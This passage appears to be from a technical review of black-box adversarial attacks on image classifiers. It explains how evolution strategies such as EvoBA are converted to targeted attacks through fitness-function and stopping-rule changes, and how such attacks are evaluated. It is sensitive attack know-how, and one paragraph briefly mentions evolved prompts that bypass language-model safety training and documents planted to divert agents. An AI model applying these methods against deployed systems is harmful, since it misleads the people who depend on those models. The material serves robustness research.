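# Targeted adversarial attacks made by changing the fitness function of an evolution strategy

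## Adversarial attacks and evolution strategies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and alters some of its pixel values, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this weakness in otherwise accurate neural networks, as Qiu, Custode and Iacca recount in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021).

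An evolution strategy can find such an image by making random variations of the current image, scoring each one, and continuing from those with the best scores. The fitness function assigns the scores, and the attacker's goal enters the search mostly through it. It can reward any mistake by the classifier or only a particular mistake that the attacker chose beforehand. In *EvoBA*, Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) presented an attack that accepts any mistake. They remarked at the end that a version for one chosen mistake would take an adapted fitness function and very little new code, but they did not try it. The remark is plausible, but how far it holds depends on what each goal requires and on how an evolution strategy uses the scores.

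### Goals, access and limits

Suppose the attacked model, a classifier, correctly assigns an image to class y, the source class. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any class other than y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t, the target class, in advance and succeeds only when the model predicts t. If the model classifies an altered image of a tabby cat as a lynx, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack with the target class "toaster" has failed. With 1,000 classes, 999 predictions count as success in an untargeted attack and only one does in a targeted attack.

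Attackers also differ in what they can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the prediction in a given direction. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the output. With score access, the output includes the class probabilities or the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Label-only access gives just the predicted label or labels. EvoBA needs more than label-only access but less than full score access, since it uses only the predicted class and the probability of that class. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the predicted class is y, so the attacker always sees the probability that the search has to lower. The same attacker usually wouldn't see the probability of a chosen class t.

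A query is one evaluation of the attacked model on one image. Queries take time, and some commercial vision services charge for them. Studies therefore set a query budget and count an attack as a failure if it is unfinished when the budget runs out. They report the number of queries an attack used alongside its success rate, which is the share of images on which it reached its goal within the limits.

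An attack also has a perturbation bound, which limits how much the image may change and has three common forms. L0 counts the altered values, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes only two values of an image, by 0.3 and 0.4, L0 is 2, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. An attacker can change every pixel slightly under an L-infinity bound, or a few pixels drastically under an L0 bound. Ilie and colleagues chose L0, partly because it fits physical tampering such as graffiti on a stop sign. A colour pixel holds three values, so they count one altered pixel of a colour photograph as three units of L0.

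### How an evolution strategy searches

In the general form given in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), an evolution strategy samples candidates from a probability distribution, evaluates the fitness of each, updates the distribution based on the results, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. No step needs a gradient of the fitness function. In an attack, each evaluation uses one query.

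Evolution strategies began as a procedure for physical experiments. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace them to students at the Technical University of Berlin, who in June 1964 used the procedure to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The students changed all variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one. Later versions have μ parents and λ offspring in each generation. In plus selection, written (μ+λ)-ES, parents and offspring compete for survival. In comma selection, written (μ,λ)-ES, only the offspring compete, and the parents drop out even when they are better than all the offspring. The best solution under comma selection can therefore get worse from one generation to the next. Beyer and Schwefel note that it can even diverge if the mutations are too strong, while plus selection at worst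 stalls.

These strategies usually select candidates by rank, so only the order of the fitness values matters, not their size. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, point out that passing the fitness through any strictly increasing function therefore leaves the run unchanged. For example, an attacker who replaces a probability with its logarithm gets the same sequence of images from the same random numbers. A new fitness function changes a rank-based search only if it ranks some candidates differently.

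**The (1+1)-ES** is the oldest form, with one parent and one offspring. From the current solution x it draws x′ = x + σu, where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ is the step size, and x′ replaces x if it is at least as fit. The one-fifth rule sets σ. When more than one trial in five succeeds, the steps are probably too small, so σ grows; when fewer succeed, σ shrinks. In Auger and Hansen's version, a success multiplies σ by a factor γ greater than 1 and a failure multiplies it by γ^(−1/4), so four failures cancel one success and σ stays level on average when exactly one fifth of trials succeed. One fifth is a compromise between the best success rates for two textbook landscapes, a round bowl (about 0.27) and a narrow corridor. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) applies the rule to the number of offspring in a genetic algorithm.

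**CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns the directions in which to sample. It draws each generation from a multivariate normal distribution with a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. Hansen pictures this distribution as an ellipsoid. It is a sphere while C is the identity matrix, and as C adapts it stretches along directions that have produced good candidates. After each generation, m moves to an average of the μ best points, weighted toward the best, and other rules update C and σ. Ideally, the ellipsoid comes to match the contour lines of the fitness function. For n variables, C has n(n+1)/2 free entries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so C would have about 11 billion free entries. Qiu and colleagues, who used CMA-ES for attacks, instead evolved a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the image. This reduces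 the problem to 3,072 variables and about 4.7 million free entries, but it restricts the search to blocky patterns.

**Natural evolution strategies**, or NES, treat the search as the climbing of a slope that nobody can observe directly. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, define the quantity to climb as the expected fitness of a sample from the search distribution, and show that random samples are enough to estimate its gradient. For a normal distribution with mean m and a fixed step size σ, the estimate for m is

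(1 / λσ²) · Σ f(z_k)(z_k − m),

where z_1 to z_λ are the samples and f is the fitness. Each random displacement from the mean gets a weight equal to its fitness, and the weighted sum tends to point uphill. The plain version is unstable, because the updates blow up when σ is small and all but vanish when it is large. NES therefore follows the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much the distribution changes and not by how much its parameters do. The formula uses the size of f as well as its order, so a probability and its logarithm can lead to different searches. Wierstra and colleagues remove that dependence with an optional step, fitness shaping, that makes the update depend on the ranking alone. The simple variant with constant σ often goes by the bare name "evolution strategies" in machine learning. According to *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution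 Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019), it coincides with a classic comma strategy with one parent only if the shaping gives all the weight to the single best sample.

Genetic algorithms and differential evolution, two relatives of evolution strategies, also appear often in the attack literature. A genetic algorithm selects parents from a population of candidates by fitness, produces offspring by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and then mutates them. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, choose each parent as the fittest of three candidates, swap a segment between two parents, and add normally distributed noise. An evolution strategy may also recombine parents, but as Beyer and Schwefel describe it, the parents are chosen at random and fitness is used only afterwards, to select the survivors.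 Differential evolution mutates a member of the population by adding a scaled difference between two others, so the steps shorten as the population contracts. A new candidate replaces an existing member only if its fitness is at least as good. Su and colleagues used this method to find attacks that alter a single pixel. All of these searches use fitness values to represent the attacker's goal, so the suggestion to retarget an attack by rewriting its fitness function applies to them as much as to EvoBA.

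### EvoBA

EvoBA is a much plainer strategy than CMA-ES or NES. Its inputs are the attacked model, the image x, the correct class y, a query budget Q, an L0 limit ε, a pixel batch size B and a generation size G. The pseudocode runs to twenty lines:

1. Lines 1 to 3 make x the first parent, spend one query on it and store p_y, the probability that the model gives to class y.
2. Line 4 keeps the loop going while the parent differs from x in fewer than ε values and the query count is below Q.
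3. Lines 5 to 7 open two empty lists, for the children and their fitness values, and draw one batch of at most B pixel positions uniformly at random. All children of the generation share this batch.
4. Lines 8 to 12 copy the parent G times and put fresh random values into the chosen pixels of each copy, drawn uniformly from the full range that a pixel can take.
5. Lines 13 to 17 query the model on each child as it is made. If the predicted class is not y, the attack returns that child and stops. Otherwise the child gets the fitness 1 − p_y.
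6. Lines 18 and 19 make the child with the highest fitness the new parent.
7. Line 20 reports failure if the loop runs out of queries or of L0.

The fitness 1 − p_y is the summed probability of all the wrong classes, so it does not show which of them is becoming more likely. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that lowering p_y is only a proxy for the real goal of changing the prediction, though in practice it often does change it.

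Line 19 replaces the parent with the best of the G children without comparing the two, so the parent is replaced even if every child is worse. No later line uses the p_y that line 2 stores. In the notation of Beyer and Schwefel, this is comma selection with one parent. SimBA, a simple attack that Ilie and colleagues use as their main comparison, keeps a change only if it lowers p_y. EvoBA also doesn't adapt a step size or learn directions. Its only safeguard against bad steps is a larger G, which lets it try more random values for the same pixels and makes it more likely that one of them helps.

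Ilie and colleagues tested EvoBA against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that serves as a standard test. They drew 50 images at random from those the model classified correctly, and set an L0 limit of 1,000 and a limit of 10,000 queries. With B = 1 and G = 15, EvoBA changed the prediction on all 50 images and needed 1,242 queries on average, with a median of 728.5. Successful attacks altered 247 values on average. Raising G to 20 lowered that figure to 211 but raised the average number of queries to 1,413, as one would expect when each pixel gets more trials.

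These numbers closely match the pseudocode. At three values per pixel, 247 altered values are about 82 pixels, and at 15 queries per generation, 1,242 queries are about 83 generations, so the average attack recoloured about one pixel per generation until the prediction flipped. At that rate, a run reaches the L0 limit after about 334 generations, or roughly 5,000 queries, so a harder attack with these settings would reach that limit before using the nominal budget of 10,000 queries.

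The comparison with other attacks is only approximate. The success rates for two versions of SimBA on ImageNet, 98.6% and 97.8%, come from SimBA's own paper. AutoZOOM, a more complex attack that estimates gradients, also reached 100%, with 1,695 queries on average, but against a different network. A 100% success rate on 50 images is also compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

A more informative baseline is the purely random attack that Ilie and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. This attack alters a limited number of pixels at random and starts again from the original image after each failure, so no fitness function guides it. It fooled the model on 69.5% of the images, altering about 97 values on average. EvoBA succeeded on all 2,000 images it was tested on and altered only about 18. Selection clearly helps, but random changes are enough for more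 than two thirds of the images when any misclassification counts as success. They would probably succeed much less often if the model had to choose one particular class. EvoBA's untargeted results can't show whether selection would help there, because a search can do well in untargeted tests without steering toward a particular class.

In their plans for future work, in the paper's conclusion, Ilie and colleagues call targeted attacks an "immediate extension" of EvoBA that could be made by adapting the fitness function, which "requires minimal changes in the implementation". All of their experiments are untargeted. They discuss GenAttack, a genetic algorithm with published targeted results, but don't compare it numerically with EvoBA because GenAttack's developers reported no untargeted results. Their claim about minimal changes is best read as a statement about code, and in that sense it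 is probably right. They don't estimate how often the targeted attack would succeed or how many queries it would use.

### What papers mean by "target"

Other papers use the word "target" in several senses, which makes such estimates harder to find. Ilie and colleagues call the classifier under attack the "target model" and the picture they alter the "target image", although their paper includes no targeted attacks. Qiu and colleagues use "target" both for the networks they attack and for the class they want those networks to predict.

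Nesmachnow and Toutouh use the word "target" in a more misleading way. They generate images of a requested class k with a neural network, and search for ones that a classifier gets wrong. One of their two fitness functions rewards a small gap between the two highest class probabilities together with a low probability for k; the other rewards low confidence in every class. Neither rewards a wrong class chosen in advance. They define k as "the target label to attack", but k is the correct class, so it is a source class and the attack is untargeted. A reader who relied on the word "target" rather than on the fitness functions and the test for success would wrongly count their success rates, up to 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for object images, as evidence about targeted attacks.

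### Evolutionary attacks in 2026

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey representative work from 2018 to 2026. For image classifiers, they describe a move from attacks that use the model's scores toward attacks that need less feedback and fewer queries. GenAttack evolves its perturbations using class probabilities, while the later SparseEvo and EvoIBA use only the top label. Evolutionary search has also been used to alter text, speech, graphs and malware, and then to attack generative models and agents. These attacks evolve prompts that bypass a language model's safety training, documents planted where a retrieval system will find them, and content that diverts an agent from its task. The survey describes attacks on agents as a still emerging area.

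Dong and colleagues also point out a weakness in existing studies that is directly relevant to EvoBA. An evolutionary attack's performance depends on the search algorithm, the way candidates are represented, the fitness function, the quality of the feedback and the query budget. Studies often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them. Dong and colleagues want more controlled comparisons with other black-box searches. Testing what Ilie and colleagues suggested requires an even narrower comparison, in which the same search is run on the same model and images under the same limits and only the goal changes.

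## How the fitness function changes when a class is chosen

Let p_k be the probability that the attacked model assigns to class k, with y the source class and t the target class. EvoBA maximises 1 − p_y, and Qiu and colleagues maximise −log p_y in their untargeted attacks. Neither formula contains t, so a search that uses either one reaches a chosen class only by chance.

### The targeted formulas

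The simplest fitness function for a target class t is its probability, p_t, which *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) maximises. Qiu and colleagues maximise log p_t. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the log-odds, which are log p_t minus the logarithm of the sum of all the other probabilities. The margin is log p_t minus the logarithm of the highest other probability. *ZOO* (2017), which estimates gradients from queries, uses the margin for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

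| Goal | Fitness, to maximise | Loss, to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 − p_y | p_y |
| Untargeted | −log p_y | log p_y |
| Untargeted, margin | log(highest other than p_y) − log p_y | log p_y − log(highest other than p_y) |
| Targeted | p_t | −p_t |
| Targeted | log p_t | −log p_t |
| Targeted, log-odds | log p_t − log(sum of the others) | log(sum of the others) − log p_t |
| Targeted, margin | log p_t − log(highest other than p_t) | log(highest other than p_t) − log p_t |

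Some papers maximise a fitness and others minimise a loss, and multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. The sign is easy to get wrong when converting an untargeted attack into a targeted one. The cross-entropy loss for a class is minus the logarithm of that class's probability. An untargeted attack maximises this loss for the correct class, y. Replacing y with the target class, t, without also changing the sign would maximise −log p_t, which pushes the model away from t. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) maximise the loss for the correct class in untargeted attacks and minus the loss for the target class in targeted attacks.

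Papers that work with logits often write these formulas differently. If z_k is the logit of class k, then p_k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j, and the cross-entropy for t, −log p_t, becomes −z_t + log Σ e^(z_j). The common denominator cancels in the margin, which leaves z_t minus the highest other logit, so an attacker gets the same margin from logits as from probabilities. Using the logit z_t alone is different, because p_t may fall even as z_t rises if the logit of a rival class rises faster.

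Unlike the other targeted formulas, the margin is positive exactly when the model predicts t. The value of p_t alone determines whether t is the top class only when it is above 1/2, where t must be, or below 1/K, where t can't be (K is the number of classes). With 1,000 classes, any value between 0.001 and 0.5 could go either way. For example, an attack with a p_t of 0.4 succeeds if the most likely other class has a probability of 0.3 and fails if it has 0.45.

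*ZOO* also limits the margin loss to a minimum of −κ, where the attacker sets κ at zero or higher. With κ = 0, all successful images tie at a loss of zero, while the ranking of the unsuccessful ones doesn't change.

### Converting EvoBA line by line

Making EvoBA targeted takes few edits to its pseudocode. The attacker passes in the target class t, either with y or in place of it. Line 15 must stop the search when the predicted class equals t, instead of when it differs from y. Line 17 must set each child's fitness to p_t or another targeted formula, instead of 1 − p_y. Lines 18 and 19, which make the child with the highest fitness the next parent, stay the same because higher values are better for all of these fitness functions.

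The attack doesn't work as intended unless both the fitness and the stopping test change. If only the fitness changes, the search moves toward t but returns the first image that the model misclassifies, whatever the wrong class is. If only the stopping test changes, the search keeps lowering p_y after the source class y is no longer the top prediction, and it reaches t only if t happens to gain enough of the probability that y loses.

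The one-pixel attack, an earlier evolutionary attack, also needed changes to both the fitness function and the stopping rule. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes its targeted and untargeted versions as differing only in their fitness functions, but Su and colleagues also changed the stopping rule. Their targeted searches stopped early once p_t exceeded 50%, which guarantees success but can happen well after the prediction has changed. Their untargeted searches on ImageNet stopped once p_y fell below 5%. With 1,000 classes, y could still be the top class at that point, so Su and colleagues then compared p_y with the highest other probability to check whether the attack had succeeded.

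Making the attack targeted also requires more output from the attacked model. Ilie and colleagues require only the top class and its probability for EvoBA, but the targeted version needs p_t, the probability of the target class t, even when t ranks 700th.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a partial-information setting between these cases, in which the attacker sees the probabilities of only the top k classes. The attacker can use p_t when t is in the top k, but needs a substitute for it until then. Whether a targeted EvoBA needs only minimal changes to attack a real service therefore depends as much on what the service returns as on the code.

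### Which formulas give the same search

Three of the four targeted formulas, p_t, log p_t and the log-odds, are interchangeable in EvoBA because they rank candidates in the same order. The probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p_t and the log-odds equal log(p_t / (1 − p_t)). For p_t strictly between 0 and 1, both log p_t and the log-odds rise strictly with p_t. In untargeted attacks, 1 − p_y and −log p_y are also interchangeable, because both fall strictly as p_y rises.

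A search that uses only the ranking therefore runs identically with any of the three targeted formulas, given the same random numbers. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) states the general result and notes that it also holds for pattern search and the Nelder-Mead method, two older gradient-free methods. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) states it for CMA-ES.

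EvoBA belongs to this group because it picks the child with the highest fitness, regardless of the margin. Attacks that accept a change only if it lowers the loss also belong to it. One of these is *Square Attack* (2019), a random search that recolours square patches of the image. Its targeted version minimises the cross-entropy for t, and the paper says this loss has the advantage of involving the scores of all classes. That is correct, but p_t also involves them, through the softmax denominator. Replacing the cross-entropy with −p_t would leave every run unchanged, apart from rounding.

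The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy doesn't have this invariance. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020), its behaviour stays the same only when the fitness function f is replaced by af + b with a > 0. The logarithm isn't of that form, though a straight line approximates it well over a narrow range of p_t.

For p_t and the log-odds to rank images the same way, the outputs must also sum to 1. Ilyas and colleagues report that Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, which did not sum to 1. With such a service, the sum of the other scores can change while the score of t stays the same, so the log-odds and the raw score can rank two images differently.

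The margin can differ from the other three even with proper probabilities. The highest probability among the other K − 1 classes is at most 1 − p_t, when one of them has all the remaining probability, and at least (1 − p_t)/(K − 1), when they share it equally. The margin therefore exceeds the log-odds by between 0 and log(K − 1). With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds, and the targeted and untargeted goals coincide because t is the only wrong class and p_t = 1 − p_y. With three or more classes, the margin and p_t can rank two candidates differently. They are certain to give the same ranking only when the odds of t are more than K − 1 times as high for one candidate as for the other. On ImageNet, K − 1 is 999.

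Early in an attack, the margin and the log-odds usually differ only slightly. If the model gives y nearly all the probability, the highest probability among classes other than t is close to 1 − p_t, so the two measures are nearly equal. The difference grows as y loses probability to several other classes.

### Four candidates compared

Suppose one generation of EvoBA contains four children of a cat image, the target class is dog, and the only other classes are fox and car.

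| Candidate | cat (y) | fox | dog (t) | car | 1 − p_y | Log-odds of dog | Margin of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −3.18 | −2.71 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −2.09 | −1.96 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −2.94 | −2.20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.65 | −2.31 | −1.36 |

The untargeted fitness ranks the four children D, C, A, B, from best to worst. The target probability p_t, log p_t and the log-odds all rank them B, D, C, A. For an attacker who targets the class "dog" and uses p_t, the best child is therefore B, which the untargeted fitness ranks last. The margin ranks them D, B, C, A.

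If the children are queried in alphabetical order, the original untargeted EvoBA stops at C, because the model predicts fox for it. The attack returns C as a success after three queries and never queries D. In the targeted attack, C is a failure and a fairly poor candidate for the next parent, so the attack goes on to query D. It then chooses B as the next parent if the fitness function is p_t, or D if the fitness function is the margin.

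D also shows that 1 − p_y is only a proxy for success in untargeted attacks. It has the highest untargeted fitness of the four, but the model still predicts cat, by 0.35 to 0.33. The untargeted margin handles this case correctly, since it is 0.12 for C and −0.06 for D.

The size of a negative margin is how much the logit of t would have to rise to tie with the highest logit, if all other logits stayed fixed. D is closer by this measure, at 1.36 compared with 1.96 for B. However, the dog is already second in B and has only the cat to overtake, while in D it has to overtake the cat, the fox and the car. A change that lowered only the cat's logit could therefore complete the attack from B but not from D. The definitions don't determine which kind of change an attacker is more likely to find.

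*Square Attack* reports that its search used queries less efficiently with the targeted margin than with the cross-entropy for t, particularly on ImageNet. The search accepts a change only when the loss falls, so the difference must come from how the two formulas order images, not from the size of their values. The paper hypothesizes that the strongest rival class keeps changing from one step to the next, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

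Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Starting from D, a first step lowers the cat's probability from 0.35 to 0.30 and raises the fox's to 0.34 and the car's to 0.27, while the dog's stays at 0.09. The highest rival probability falls from 0.35 to 0.34, so the margin improves and the search accepts the step. A second step lowers the fox to 0.30 but raises the cat to 0.335 and the car to 0.275. The highest rival probability is now 0.335, so the margin improves again and the search accepts this step too. After both steps, the cat is almost back at its starting probability and the dog is still at 0.09. If the search had used p_t as its fitness, neither step would have counted as an improvement. The example makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't test it.

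The margin remains a reasonable choice for untargeted attacks despite *Square Attack*'s result. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the margin for untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy for targeted ones. Its random search changes only a few pixels, so its limits resemble EvoBA's.

The logarithm inside the margin also matters, even in a rank-based search, because it can change how images rank against each other. *ZOO* recommends it because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the logarithm lessens this dominance while preserving the order of the classes within an image. If the margin were the plain difference between p_t and the highest other probability, candidates A, B, C and D would score −0.56, −0.67, −0.40 and −0.26. Their order would be D, C, A, B, with B dropping from second place to last.

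### When the size of the fitness matters

Some searches also use the distances between fitness values, so p_t, log p_t and the log-odds are not interchangeable for them. The difference is easiest to calculate for softmax selection. Alzantot and colleagues give each member of the population a chance of becoming a parent proportional to e^(F/τ), where F is its fitness and τ is a temperature. A lower temperature favours the best members more strongly.

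With τ = 1 and F = p_t, candidates A to D would have nearly equal chances of becoming a parent: 24.2%, 25.9%, 24.4% and 25.4%. With F = log p_t, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so each chance is proportional to p_t, which gives 13.8%, 37.9%, 17.2% and 31.0%. The log-odds give 13.2%, 39.0%, 16.6% and 31.2%. The difference between raw and logarithmic fitness grows as p_t gets smaller. For two candidates with p_t values of 0.00001 and 0.00002, softmax on the raw values gives chances that differ by only a few parts in a million, while softmax on the logarithms makes the second candidate twice as likely to become a parent. A much lower temperature could separate the raw values, but it would have to change as p_t grew.

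Alzantot and colleagues say they preferred the log-odds to p_t because the log-odds also reward a fall in the other classes' probabilities, and because the logarithm helps with numerical problems. But the sum of the other probabilities has to fall whenever p_t rises, so the extra term rewards nothing new. The term also hardly affects selection while p_t is small, so most of the advantage over raw p_t in their search would have to come from the logarithm.

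Their crossover rule depends on the sign of the fitness as well as its size. It takes each pixel value from the first parent with a probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness values. The log-odds are negative whenever p_t is below one half, and when both parents' values are negative, the fitter parent gets the smaller share. Parent B, for example, is fitter than parent A, but its share is 2.09 / 5.27, or about 40%. With p_t as the fitness, its share would be 73%. Alzantot and colleagues also call these shares selection probabilities, and if their program uses the softmax chances here, the fitter parent gets the larger share.

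Natural evolution strategies depend on the size of the fitness values in a less obvious way. Ilyas and colleagues estimate a gradient by drawing random directions u and querying the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ sets the noise strength. They multiply each u by the difference between the two probabilities and average the results. When σ is very small, the difference in p_t is about 2σ times the slope of p_t along u, and the difference in log p_t is about that number divided by the current p_t. This divisor is the same for every direction, so the two gradient estimates point the same way and differ only in length. Ilyas and colleagues use only the sign of each coordinate when they take a step, so choosing p_t or log p_t has no effect in this limit.

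With stronger noise, the estimates from p_t and log p_t can point in different directions. Suppose that p_t is 0.20 and 0.10 at the two ends of one random direction, and 0.04 and 0.01 at the two ends of another. The differences in p_t are 0.10 and 0.03, so the first direction has more influence on the estimate from p_t. The differences in log p_t are 0.69 and 1.39, so the second has more influence on the estimate from log p_t. If the first direction increases a pixel value and the second decreases it by the same amount, following the estimate from p_t would increase the value and following the estimate from log p_t would decrease it.

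The claim that p_t and log p_t agree for very small noise holds for paired samples, or for an unlimited number of unpaired ones, but not for a few unpaired samples. Without pairing, the estimate weights each random direction by the whole fitness value. A finite set of unpaired directions never averages exactly to zero, so adding a constant to the fitness changes the estimate. At p_t = 0.00001, log p_t is about −11.5, a large constant that adds noise unless the attacker subtracts a baseline.

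Extreme fitness values can also dominate the gradient estimate. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that they can distort the gradient and make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. One common remedy is standardisation, which *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes as subtracting the mean fitness of a generation and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels an added constant or a common factor but does not remove the curve of the logarithm. The rank-based fitness shaping of Wierstra and colleagues removes that curve too, so the choice among p_t, log p_t and the log-odds no longer matters. Choosing the margin instead still matters because it can change the ranks.

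Meunier and colleagues mention that the (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES optimise a quantile of the fitness, such as the median, while plain NES optimises its expected value. This difference explains much of the above. The median of log p_t is the logarithm of the median of p_t, so taking the logarithm doesn't change which image has the higher median, but it can change which has the higher average. Suppose that noise around one image always gives p_t = 0.10, while noise around another gives 0.01 or 0.25 with equal chance. The average p_t is higher for the second image (0.13 against 0.10), but the average log p_t is higher for the first (−2.30 against −3.00). An attacker who averages repeated queries to a model that randomises its answers also has to choose between averaging p_t and averaging log p_t.

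The size of the fitness values also matters when the fitness is added to another term. *ZOO* adds the squared length of the perturbation to its loss, so replacing a probability in that loss with its logarithm changes how much extra perturbation a given gain in probability can offset.

### What the new fitness leaves unchanged

A targeted fitness function directs the search toward the chosen class, but it doesn't bring the starting image any closer to that class. Suppose the model gives a cat image a probability of 0.99 for cat, 0.004 for lynx and 0.00001 for toaster. The lynx logit is then 5.5 below the cat logit, and the toaster logit is 11.5 below it. An untargeted attack can succeed by closing the smallest of the 999 gaps between cat and another class, while an attack that targets "toaster" has to close the gap of 11.5. As long as y is the model's top class, the targeted gap is at least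 as large as the untargeted one.

A very small p_t can also be rounded to zero. If a service rounds its probabilities to four decimals, it returns zero for the toaster on the original image and probably on all the children in the first generations. The children then tie under every formula in the table that uses p_t, so EvoBA chooses among them arbitrarily. Taking the logarithm can't restore the lost digits, but an attacker who receives the logits can avoid this problem by calculating log p_t from them.

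EvoBA doesn't use elitism, the rule that the best solution so far survives, and this may also do more harm when a class is chosen. How often it does harm depends on how often a random change raises p_t. If each child independently had a 20% chance of beating its parent, at least one of 15 would do so in about 96% of generations. With a 5% chance the figure falls to 54%, and with a 1% chance to 14%. These chances are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a targeted EvoBA. All the children in an EvoBA generation also change the same pixels, so their chances aren't independent, and the true figures would be lower for the same average chance. Keeping the parent when no child beats it would take one comparison and no extra queries, but it would change the search, not the fitness function.

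The L0 limit may be the most serious obstacle. EvoBA recolours new pixels in every generation and never restores old ones, so with the ImageNet settings it reaches the limit after about 5,000 queries. This figure is calculated from the algorithm and its settings, not measured in an experiment, and it ignores the few times EvoBA picks the same pixel twice. Ilie and colleagues give a looser upper bound on queries, the smaller of (ε/B) × G and Q, which comes to 10,000 because the formula leaves out the three units of L0 that each recoloured pixel adds.

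The lower ceiling hardly mattered in the published untargeted test, but it could end a longer targeted search early. Doubling the L0 limit to 2,000 or raising G to 30 would let the search use the whole budget of 10,000 queries, although the extra children from a higher G would only try more colours for the same pixels. For a budget of 100,000 queries, the attacker would need either an L0 limit of about 20,000 (roughly 13% of the pixels) or 300 children per generation. Adding elitism would also help, since a generation without an improvement would use queries without increasing L0.

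SimBA, the simple attack that Ilie and colleagues used as a baseline, has a similar weakness under an L2 bound. *Square Attack* reports that SimBA's success rate levels off because the attack only adds to the perturbation and can't correct its earlier choices. Sparse-RS avoids this problem by changing a fixed number of pixels from the start. At each step it restores some of them to their original values, recolours the same number of others, and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. It can therefore keep searching until the query budget runs out.

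Croce and colleagues' results suggest that a targeted search would need that time. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, allowing 150 changed pixels, or at most 450 values. The untargeted version succeeded on every image, in 359 queries on average. The targeted version, with a budget of 100,000 queries, succeeded on 95.6% of the images and needed 14,470 on average, with a median of 6,960. They had also reduced the share of pixels that the search swaps at first, so the new loss was not the only change. The perturbations used less than half of the 1,000 values that EvoBA may alter, so an L0 limit of that size can leave enough room for a targeted attack. But the median search took more than the roughly 5,000 queries that EvoBA can make before it uses up its allowance.

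## How targeted attacks are measured

Croce and colleagues reported a 95.6% success rate for targeted Sparse-RS on a particular set of images, each with its own target class, under one perturbation bound and one query budget. Changing any of these could have changed the rate considerably. Researchers also count queries in several ways, two of which give averages of about 4,200 and 9,600 for the same runs.

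### The usual protocol

A standard targeted test starts with images that the model classifies correctly. The researchers assign each image a target class, fix a perturbation bound and a query budget, and run the attack. The attack succeeds only if it finds, within the query budget, an image inside the bound that the model assigns to the target class. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (October 2026) followed most of this protocol in *STROKE* to test an attack that paints thin rectangles on photographs. They gave each of 500 ImageNet images one random target class, fixed throughout the attack, and reported results at limits of 5,000 and 10,000 queries.

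Gupta and colleagues use a looser perturbation bound than usual. Their attack adds rectangles until they cover an average of 1% or 2% of the pixels across a batch of images, then only adjusts the existing rectangles. A single image can therefore exceed the stated percentage, which they call nominal.

A targeted attack fails if the model predicts a third class, neither the original nor the target, as Ilyas and colleagues state. Su and colleagues call such an attack "semi-successful", but they don't count it as a success either. If the model randomises its answers, a single prediction of the target class t may be luck, so a test may require several in a row.

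*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly. This matters a great deal in an untargeted test. The network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked has an accuracy of 78%, so an untargeted test on random images would begin with about 22% of them already misclassified. In a targeted test with t drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes, only about 0.2 in 1,000 images would be expected to start in their target class. Ilyas and colleagues say that they chose their images at random but not whether the network had to classify them correctly, an omission that probably makes little difference for their targeted attacks.

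Some correctly classified images are harder to attack than others. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that images far from the model's decision boundary take more queries, using *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark with 29 query-based attacks. Researchers can keep the sample from favouring an attack by using the same images across studies. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with the same identifiers as in RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models.

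### Choosing the target class

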